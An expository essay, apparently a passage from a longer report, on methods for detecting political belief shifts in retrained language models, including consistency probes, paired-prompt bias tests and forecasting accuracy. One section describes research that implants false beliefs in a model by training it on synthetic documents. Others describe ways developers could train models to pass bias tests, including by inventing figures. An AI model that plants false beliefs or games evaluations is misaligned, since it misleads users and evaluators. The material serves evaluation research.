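Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of 16 models from eight companies, 14 had positive average scores, up to +16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. The inconsistency appeared only when a model had to form its own judgement. When a scenario stated the true rate, for instance that a university admits 25% of applicants, every model repeated it and scored zero.

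They also compared eleven models before and after post-training. The score fell in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It rose by 53.5 points in the one Gemma model and fell by 2.8 in the one Mistral model. Before post-training, only about 60% of the answers from the two largest Llama models were usable, and only 11% of those from the Mistral model.

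The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are too strong for this score, because its sign shows only whether the two estimates add up to more or less than 100%. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, for a score of −8, which counts as pessimistic. A model that gave 20% to passing and 72% to failing would get the same score. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 because its estimates averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure, so it overstated both.

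The experiment therefore shows that post-training can raise this total in one family of models and lower it in another. The total could be high because a model tends to agree with whatever a question proposes, or low because it tends to say no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly toward answering yes and others toward answering no.

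### A political version of inverted pairs

Ten of OptimismBench's scenarios concern public policy, such as congestion pricing, but none assigns success or failure to a political side. The adaptation below is a proposal.

Evaluators would replace success and failure with two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, such that side A would welcome one and side B the other. For a state that has raised its minimum wage, the outcomes could be that teenage employment is lower a year later, or that it is the same or higher. Because the original score ignores which estimate is which, they would report two numbers:

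- Excess = P(A's outcome) + P(B's outcome) − 100
- Lean = [P(A's outcome) + 100 − P(B's outcome)] ÷ 2

The lean is the average of the model's direct probability for A's outcome and the probability implied by its answer to question B. If the old checkpoint gives A's outcome 60% and B's outcome 50%, the excess is +10 points and the lean is 55%. If retraining swaps the two numbers, the lean drops to 45% but the excess is still +10, so the original score would not detect the change.

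A change in lean shows that the model moved toward B, but that move may have been a correction. To find evidence of slant without waiting for outcomes, evaluators need an inconsistency that has a direction. In OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama tested for one by giving models steadily stronger evidence in a series of steps and checking whether their estimates moved steadily too. Five recent models failed this check in 28% to 33% of cases in English, though they broke the conjunction rule in no more than 10%.

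Evaluators could write matched series in which evidence builds up, half for claims that A would welcome and half for claims that B would welcome. Suppose the old checkpoint makes as many mistakes on one half as on the other, but the new one often fails to raise its estimate as evidence for A's claims accumulates. A developer could defend a lower estimate of A's claims as a correction, but not an estimate that falls as the evidence gets stronger.

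The test's wording would need care, because a loaded phrase in one half could easily change the model's estimates more than retraining did. When Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or one discouraging sentence to a scenario, estimates for the two versions differed by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for a Claude Sonnet model.

### Whether a model's starting view predicts its changes of mind

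Another probe concerns what happens to a belief while a model reasons. A person who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so a rational reasoner's next change of mind should be unpredictable from its present view. Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test it by fitting a line:

change in probability = constant + M × starting probability

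The ideal score M is zero. If M is positive, high starting estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the reasoning strengthens whatever view the model began with.

They tested six models with three different system prompts on three kinds of question: forecasts, whether a conference would accept a research paper, and debates from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on the Reddit debates. At 0.103, a model that starts at 80% moves about six points further upward at each step than one that starts at 20%. Telling the models to think critically hardly reduced the average (0.072, against 0.075 with no instruction).

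On forecasts, higher scores went with worse Brier scores, but the paper does not show the same link for conference decisions. The Reddit debates have no outcomes to check. The measurements also depend on another model, usually GPT-4o, to estimate how confident each piece of reasoning sounds. Its estimates correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each.

A model can get a positive score without being stubborn. Suppose it starts out underconfident, giving 60% to claims that are usually true and 40% to claims that are usually false, then moves to 80% and 20% after reasoning. Its score would be strongly positive even though its calibration improved. A model that never changes its estimates gets a perfect score of zero, which a developer could achieve by training it to commit to an answer in its first sentence.

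The test could also use side tags, although He and colleagues did not. If reasoning tends to raise a model's estimates for side A's claims and lower its estimates for side B's, whatever the starting point, an evaluator can predict the direction of those changes from the side tags alone. That would mean a fault in either the first estimates or the reasoning. If the pattern appears only after retraining, the evaluator should check whether the first estimates or the reasoning changed.

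### The same study with the opposite conclusion

People often judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with a table of results that is easy to misread. Suppose 300 cities ban carrying handguns in public and 120 do not, and crime falls in 225 of the cities with a ban and 100 of those without one. These figures are evidence against the ban, because crime fell in 75% of the cities with it and 83% of those without it. They seem to favour the ban if you compare only the counts, 225 and 100. Swapping the words "fell" and "rose" makes the same numbers evidence for the ban.

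Some participants saw such a table presented as a skin cream trial, and others saw it presented as a gun control study. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) recounts that people made more mistakes when the correct reading went against their politics, and that skill with numbers could make this worse.

Language models may not share the human pattern. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reran four political experiments on ten models without assigning them a political identity. The original experiments had, for example, told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation and others their opinion. No model's responses correlated strongly with people's; the highest correlation was 0.53. Many comparisons were impossible because models declined to give opinions, including every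 comparison for Claude 4.5 Haiku. None of the four experiments tested whether judgments of a study change when its conclusion is reversed, so a model could differ from people in all of them and still be biased in how it judges evidence.

In a related experiment, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025, *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*) had ChatGPT score each of 1,490 articles from eight pairs of rival schools of sociology under different instructions. Articles scored highest when ChatGPT was told to follow their school, and lowest when it was told to follow the rival school and devalue theirs. If a few lines of instruction can change how a model rates the same article's quality, retraining presumably can too.

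To run a flipped-conclusion test on two checkpoints, evaluators would write two versions of a study that differ only in the direction of the result. Each checkpoint would read the versions in separate conversations, rate each version's methods, and estimate the probability that its conclusion is true before and after reading it.

A supporting result and an opposing result from the same study need not move the model's probability by the same number of points. Suppose the model starts out 80% confident that an effect is real. The study is three times as likely to report an effect if the effect is real as if it isn't, and three times as likely to report no effect if the effect isn't real as if it is. By Bayes' rule, a supporting result should raise the probability to 92%, and an opposing result should lower it to 57%. These changes are 12 and 23 points, but both are 1.1 in log-odds, so evaluators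 should compare changes in log-odds.

Even then, Baron and Jost's objection applies, since a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the study. Comparing the old and new checkpoints helps. If both start from the same probability, but the new one is much harsher on studies that favour side A, surprise can't explain the difference. A developer could still pass this test by training the model on obvious pairs until its ratings match, so evaluators should also use long, realistic papers where the result is easy to miss.

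### Coherent and wrong

True beliefs never contradict each other, so a contradiction between a model's stated beliefs shows that at least one is wrong. But a model with fewer contradictions doesn't necessarily have fewer errors, because false beliefs can also be consistent. For example, a model that gives a claim 90% and its negation 10% is exactly as consistent as one that gives the claim 10% and its negation 90%. A developer can therefore retrain a model from the first position to the second, a shift of 80 points, without making it fail the negation check.

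*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be practical on a large scale, even though each political claim is connected to so many others that one might expect a falsehood to cause a visible contradiction eventually. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, implanted 24 false facts in a language model and tested how deeply it absorbed them.

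Their most effective method starts with a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model turns this into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers train the target model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. After training, the model used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven, and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The false belief had spread to related beliefs, much as a true belief would have to in order to pass a consistency probe.

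The model also largely kept its implanted beliefs when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, but this only slightly lowered its acceptance of the false facts. When another model pointed out contradictions in four-turn debates, the trained model often argued back with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. The strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues describe would require this kind of training.

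The method worked less well on absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A consistency probe would catch this contradiction. But contested political claims are rarely so absurd, and usually resemble the plausible invented claims that held up best, such as one about a golfer declining to join a rival tour. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, not values or whole systems of belief, so a political outlook might be harder to implant without leaving contradictions.

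Challenging a model may also help show whether a new answer comes from retraining or from the system prompt. When Slocum and colleagues put the false facts in a system prompt instead of training them in, the model used them in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that first training models to accept facts supplied in a marked part of the prompt made such beliefs stronger than an ordinary prompt did, but they still gave way to repeated objections more easily than beliefs trained in directly. An answer that the model abandons after a few objections is therefore more likely to come from the system prompt, though a sycophantic model might also abandon a trained belief.

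### What a contradiction proves

For a claim and its negation, it is possible to calculate the least error that an inconsistency implies. If the model gives them p and q, the two signed errors always sum to p + q − 1, whichever is true. The average of their squares, which is the Brier score for the pair, is therefore at least

(p + q − 1)² ÷ 4

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, its Brier score must be at least 0.16. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the lower bound is only 0.0025, so small inconsistencies are weak evidence about accuracy. When the two probabilities sum to 1, the lower bound is zero, but the score can still be as high as 1 if the model is certain of a falsehood.

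Contradictions that appear after retraining can also show how the developer changed an answer. Suppose a new checkpoint says that a higher minimum wage does not reduce employment, but still predicts job losses whenever someone asks about a particular restaurant or shop. The retraining has probably changed the model's general answer but not its related beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also tried a technique that edits individual facts inside a model, and the edits often didn't change the model's answers to related questions. A developer who used this technique to insert a true fact could create the same contradictions, so they don't show that the new answer is false.

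## Equal treatment of opposing political requests

A model whose stated beliefs never contradict each other can still help one political side more than another. For example, it might write a rousing speech for a Democrat but fill a Republican's speech with warnings. Evaluators look for such differences with *paired prompts*, two requests identical in form but about opposing political sides. They compare the two answers, so they don't need an answer key.

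### What graders compare

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, describes how GPT-5.5 responded when asked to criticise Christianity and, separately, Islam. On Christianity, the model listed harms under ten headings, including colonialism, sexual shame and political authoritarianism, and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. On Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion. It instead criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements, and added that nearly two billion Muslims hold widely varying beliefs. Each answer could seem reasonable on its own, so the difference is obvious only to someone who reads both.

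The graders, usually other language models, look for differences in depth, such as three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, and in tone, such as writing that one politician "noted" something and another "claimed" it. They also look for refusals and for caveats attached to only one side's case. Some check whether the model applies the same standard of proof to both sides. A model that accepts an anecdote for one side's claim but requires controlled trials for the other's is reasoning badly, whichever claim is true.

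A developer can cite a high score as evidence that retraining did not move a model toward one side, but only if the two subjects are real counterparts, so that good answers about them would look alike. The grader must also have no political lean, and the developer must not have trained the model for the test.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one, with a neutral question in the middle. On immigration, one asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" and another complains that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

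- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one perspective where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, since most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

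The 30% reduction is hard to interpret for other reasons. OpenAI wrote the standard of objectivity, and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models that improved. The score also doesn't show which side the faults favour, so a developer could lower it by removing only the faults that favoured one side, which would increase the model's overall slant.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a joke or evaluating evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both answers and judged whether the first was better, the second was better, or they were similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

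Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic separately measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

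The differences between the top four models are too small to rank them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs that both graded, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But 92% overstates the graders' reliability, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who nearly always gave that verdict would usually agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation published with the test, corrects for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for these two graders was 0.55.

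The even-handedness score doesn't measure which side a model favours either. A model that scores 95% treats about 68 of the 1,350 pairs unequally. If it favoured the left in all 68 before retraining and the right in all 68 afterwards, its score would stay at 95%. Anthropic could reveal such a change by publishing how often the grader preferred each side's answer, which the grader already records.

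Accuracy plays a small part in the test. Anthropic tells the grader to consider accuracy for explanations, analysis and advice, but to judge arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness. The grader then rates only whether the two answers are similarly helpful, so two equally inaccurate answers can count as even-handed.

### The Center for AI Safety's two scores

Phan and colleagues argue that a model can avoid stating political opinions and still favour a side through its wording. They list 38 techniques that do this, such as burying an inconvenient fact in the middle of a paragraph. Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They put each subject into five templates, such as "Argue that X is bad", and use each template four times, with the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", which produces 1,000 pairs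 of answers.

Phan and colleagues report two percentages, and higher is better for both. For *Sentiment Consistency*, a grader reads the answers to two opposing requests together and rates their tone and framing as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For *Helpfulness Consistency*, a grader reads each answer alone and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. They use both measures because a model can do well on the first by hedging everything, and on the second by enthusiastically arguing for whatever the user requests.

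Helpfulness Consistency is an average over single answers, so it does not really measure consistency. A model that fully helps with every left-wing request and refuses every right-wing one scores 50%, the same as a model that gives everyone partial help. The Sentiment Consistency grader should detect the difference. It also records which side each pair of answers favours, but the Sentiment Consistency percentage leaves this out, so the score can stay the same when a model's lean reverses.

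Some of the pairs are poorly matched. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the templates require the model to argue that each is good. People disagree about how much systemic racism exists, but few would call it good, while many admire individualism. A model that argues more readily for individualism is therefore not necessarily biased toward the right.

### Training a model to pass

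Phan and colleagues also trained a model to do better on both scores. They started with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and made 1,000 training prompts from about 500 political topics on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half the prompts asked for a one-sided case, such as how good or how bad a policy is, and they rewarded the model for arguing it directly and with specifics. The other half said "Tell me about" a topic, and they rewarded the model for balance.

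To define balance, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two *anchor* answers on each topic, one as a secret left-wing activist and the other as a secret right-wing activist. They told it to appear neutral and make no incorrect claims in both roles. Gemini then rated each of Qwen's answers from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor).

The reward was highest at 3, the midpoint. The reward multiplied points for balance (4 at the midpoint, 2 for a moderate slant, 1 for a strong one) by points for substance (3 for a genuine conclusion, 1 for fence-sitting, 0 for bare description). An answer with a genuine conclusion therefore earned 12 if it was balanced and 3 if it was strongly slanted. Balanced fence-sitting earned 4.

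| | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The training moved a small model from the bottom of the main comparison to the top, above much larger models from the leading companies. Phan and colleagues scored the results with GPT-5.5 rather than the training grader, so the improvement was not just an artefact of that grader. Three other graders also ranked the trained model first, although its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the grader. One of the five test templates also appeared in the training prompts, but Sentiment Consistency rose by 33 to 40 points on requests for a paragraph, evidence or an argument, whose templates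 were not in those prompts. The gain on Anthropic's test, which uses different wording, also suggests that the model learned a general habit.

Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy before or after the training. The helpfulness grader rewarded specific dates, statistics and court cases but was not instructed to check them. A model could therefore raise its score by inventing figures.

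The training also shifted the model's opinions. Phan and colleagues asked it to choose between US policy proposals and placed its choices on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, toward the centre. A developer who claimed that the training made the model more truthful would have to explain this shift, and the experiment provides no evidence that the new opinions were better supported than the old ones.

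Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers might aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates and then recommends policy. Either target could be wrong on a factual question. The midpoint also depends on the anchors, and Phan and colleagues warn that any asymmetry between the anchors would carry over to the model. For example, a developer could move the midpoint to the right by making the right-wing anchor more extreme, and then report that the model had become balanced.

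This experiment makes a high score much weaker evidence about a developer's other changes. Any company could afford 1,000 automatically written prompts, whatever its political aims. Users would still benefit, because the model would no longer steer them by giving one camp better help. But the Center's test includes no prompts about whether a claim is true. A developer could train a model to write equally good essays for both parties and also to give false answers to direct questions about one of them.

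### Tests by outsiders

Other evaluators have asked models political questions without pairing them. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested models for The Washington Post with more than two dozen questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. He limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning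 ones.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to include context. The objection is reasonable because 30 words leave little room for a second side, but Gemini included both sides within the same limit. A very short answer also usefully shows what a model emphasizes, though it may not be typical of longer answers.

The Post's questions came from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. The researchers showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 questions and collected 180,126 judgements of which way the answers leaned. People saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Republicans perceived a left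 slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a left slant in the models of seven. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's.

Because the parties agree, these results are harder to dismiss as partisan complaint, but readers can perceive a slant even in an accurate answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think this does not explain their results, because their topics mostly concern values that facts can't settle. That argument works well for the death penalty, one of their topics, but not for a question about election fraud.

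They also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance" and "complex". A developer could therefore make a model seem less slanted to readers by training it to use cautious language, without changing any of the facts it gives.

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, with the instruction: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

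These percentages are better evidence of a consistent preference than of a strong one. A model that slightly preferred one party's policies would choose that party in almost every race, just as a devoted supporter would. The choice of candidate also depends largely on values, so neither model's choices count as errors.

Parikh later repeated the test on 30 races with web search turned off. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in its weights, the numbers set in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. With search on, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and X in 41%, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

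Grok's lean could still come from its weights even when it uses search, because the model writes its own search terms. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion, and training may have shaped those choices. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers had not written and could not see, and these may have contained instructions. To isolate the effect of retraining, an evaluator would have to test both checkpoints with search off, then test them again with identical search results. OpenAI's test excludes web search.

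Convovo, like the New York Times in its analysis of Grok, sent its questions through the API. OpenAI objected that this does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which declined to recommend a candidate in the same study. The objection matters more for estimating how many voters receive such advice than for detecting a lean, since a refusal to answer may mask one. Parikh said he later got both consumer apps to answer with simple prompts, and their recommendations largely matched his earlier results. Some voters evidently get recommendations too, as McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have been recommending candidates.

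### Why the rankings disagree

The same company can look fair on one test and slanted on another.

| | Anthropic's even-handedness test (2025) | Center for AI Safety, Sentiment Consistency (2026) | Washington Post (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 38.0% (GPT-5.5) | 80% left only |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 40.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 93% both sides |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 43% left only |
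| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 25.2% (Grok 4.3) | More left than right |

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different versions, but much of it comes from using different tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 90% when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on it, yet the Post found that OpenAI's model usually gave only left-leaning arguments. These results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still take the left's side when asked what the country should do.

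The tests also reward different behaviour. In its system prompt for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to end a persuasive piece with opposing perspectives. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 these instructions, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The Center's helpfulness grader marks an answer down for discussing opposing views at length, whereas Anthropic considers acknowledging them a good sign.

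Settings can affect scores even when the test is the same. Anthropic tested Grok 4 with its system prompt and gave it 96% for even-handedness. Phan and colleagues gave Grok 4.3 53% on Anthropic's prompts. The newer model may be less even-handed, or the grader and settings may account for part of the gap, so these two scores are poor evidence of what xAI's retraining did.

Graders can also interpret the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the graders' largest disagreement, over Llama 4, to GPT-5, which sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

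Different questions may also explain why two tests of Grok conflict. Its biased answers mostly leaned right when Forum AI asked about the news, as News Times reported, but it gave more left-leaning answers to the Post's policy questions. A model can lean one way on what government should do and the other way on current events. To find out whether retraining moved a model's opinions, evaluators should therefore run several tests on the checkpoints from before and after retraining, with the same settings and graders, and compare the changes instead of the rankings.

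### False balance

Journalists call the error of treating unequal evidence equally *false balance*. One of Anthropic's templates asks what research backs up a given position. Suppose an evaluator uses it for two opposing claims, that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and that it did not. An accurate model would cite audits and court rulings against the fraud claim, and would have little sound research to cite for it. A grader looking for equally strong evidence might mark the two responses as uneven. The developer could then raise the score by making the model present weak evidence as strong.

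Treating opposing claims as equally likely can worsen a model's Brier score, where lower is better. If the evidence makes one side's claim 90% likely, a model that assigns it 90% has an expected score of 0.09. A model that assigns 50% to both the claim and its negation has an expected score of 0.25. Retraining the first model to behave like the second would make it look more balanced and less accurate.

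False balance can also occur on moral questions. The Post asked models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered arguments on both sides. By the Post's measure, this answer was balanced, as Gemini's answers usually were, but many people would think less of a model for giving it.

Defenders of paired prompts can reply that they want equal standards, which do not require equal conclusions. A judge who demands the same proof in every trial will still convict some defendants and acquit others. Phan and colleagues similarly write that someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. On this view, a model may reject one side's claim and accept the other's, so long as it would have done the opposite if the evidence were reversed.

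The reply is sound, but the main tests follow it only in part. OpenAI's comes closest, because its grader penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and does not count factual disagreement with a user as dismissing their viewpoint. However, OpenAI itself decides which viewpoints are legitimate when it tests its own models. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but its even-handedness score depends on whether the two answers are similarly helpful. Phan and colleagues list both false balance and uneven scepticism as manipulative techniques, yet they reward the midpoint between two slanted answers.

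The Post recorded which sides an answer presented but did not weigh the evidence for them. The study of perceived slant did not weigh the evidence either, and Hall concedes that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh how slanted an answer seems. Forum AI graded accuracy as well as bias, but its headline result combines both with source selection. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on at least one of the three 90% of the time.

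An evaluator could test for equal standards by using claims matched in evidence as well as wording. Experts from both sides would choose pairs of claims with about equally strong support, one favorable to each side, and graders would compare how much the model hedges on each. A model that hedges more on one side's claims across the whole set is applying a double standard. The flipped-conclusion test, in which a model rates two versions of a study with opposite results, follows the same principle.

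The evaluator should also include lopsided pairs, in which one claim has much better evidence than the other. The weaker claim should favour the left in half of these pairs and the right in the other half. Examples of weak claims are that fraud decided the 2020 election and that nuclear power kills more people per unit of energy than coal. A model trained to sound equally confident about everything would do well on the matched pairs and badly on the lopsided ones. To do well on both, it would have to recognise which claims have better evidence, and training that taught it to do this on unfamiliar claims would have made it more accurate.

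## Forecasting accuracy on political questions

To match claims by the strength of their evidence, someone has to judge that evidence, and political opponents often judge it differently. Questions about the future avoid much of this dispute. In September 2026, nobody knew how many House seats the Democrats would win in November, so neither a developer nor a critic could have chosen the correct answer to suit themselves.

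Question writers still have some influence, because they choose the subjects, the deadlines and the source that will settle each outcome. But a critic who wants to make a model look bad, or a developer who wants to make it look good, has to guess in advance which questions it will get wrong or right.

Forecasting may also separate what people expect from what they want. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined bets on the 2024 US election and estimated traders' politics from how their zip codes voted. The Republican-leaning group put 60.3% of its money on outcomes that favoured Republicans, and the Democratic-leaning group put 59.7%. Traders don't always vote like their neighbours, so some partisan betting may not show up in these averages.

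### Running the test

A *resolved question* is a forecasting question whose outcome is now known. Both checkpoints have to answer before anyone knows it, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Once both checkpoints are final, evaluators publish the questions, the source that will settle each one, and their plan for analysing the results.
2. They give each question a side tag, which records who would welcome a "yes".
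3. They put every question to both checkpoints on the same day, with the same prompt and the same news articles, and with web search off.
4. They store the forecasts where nobody can alter them, and wait.
5. When the questions resolve, they compare the two checkpoints' Brier scores question by question and calculate each checkpoint's slant.

Tagging is easiest for elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* classed the "yes" side of each betting contract as Republican or Democratic from its wording, and left out contracts with no partisan side, such as those on which state would have the closest result. Economic questions need more care because their tags can change. A rise in unemployment is good news for whichever party is out of power, so a tag that was right in 2024 may be wrong in 2026.

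In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave every model the same 30 article summaries for each question, supplied by a news service and dated before the question closed. Lu asked each model five times and averaged its answers, which reduces the effect of random variation.

Comparing the checkpoints question by question keeps differences in question difficulty from affecting the result. Suppose the old checkpoint gives an event a 60% chance and the new one gives it 70%. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.09 if the event happens and rises from 0.36 to 0.49 if it doesn't. The *paired Brier difference* is the average of these changes over all the questions, and a negative average means the new checkpoint was more accurate.

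The wait for questions to resolve can be short, and in Lu's data it averaged 38 days from the forecast. The greater risk is that a developer withdraws the old checkpoint before evaluators collect its forecasts.

### How well AI systems forecast

If AI systems were bad forecasters, their errors would mostly reflect ignorance, and a political tilt would be hard to see. The best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In a tournament series called FutureEval, the forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

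The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest with about fifty questions a season, open to people and AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, while the summer contest was still running. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second, the first time one had won. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, but the results agree with FutureEval's.

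ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from betting markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data series such as economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using a human baseline that hasn't been updated since then, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest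 in the answer.

Most of these leading systems combine several models with search tools and other software. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A company's forecasting system ranking high therefore doesn't show how well a single checkpoint forecasts on its own.

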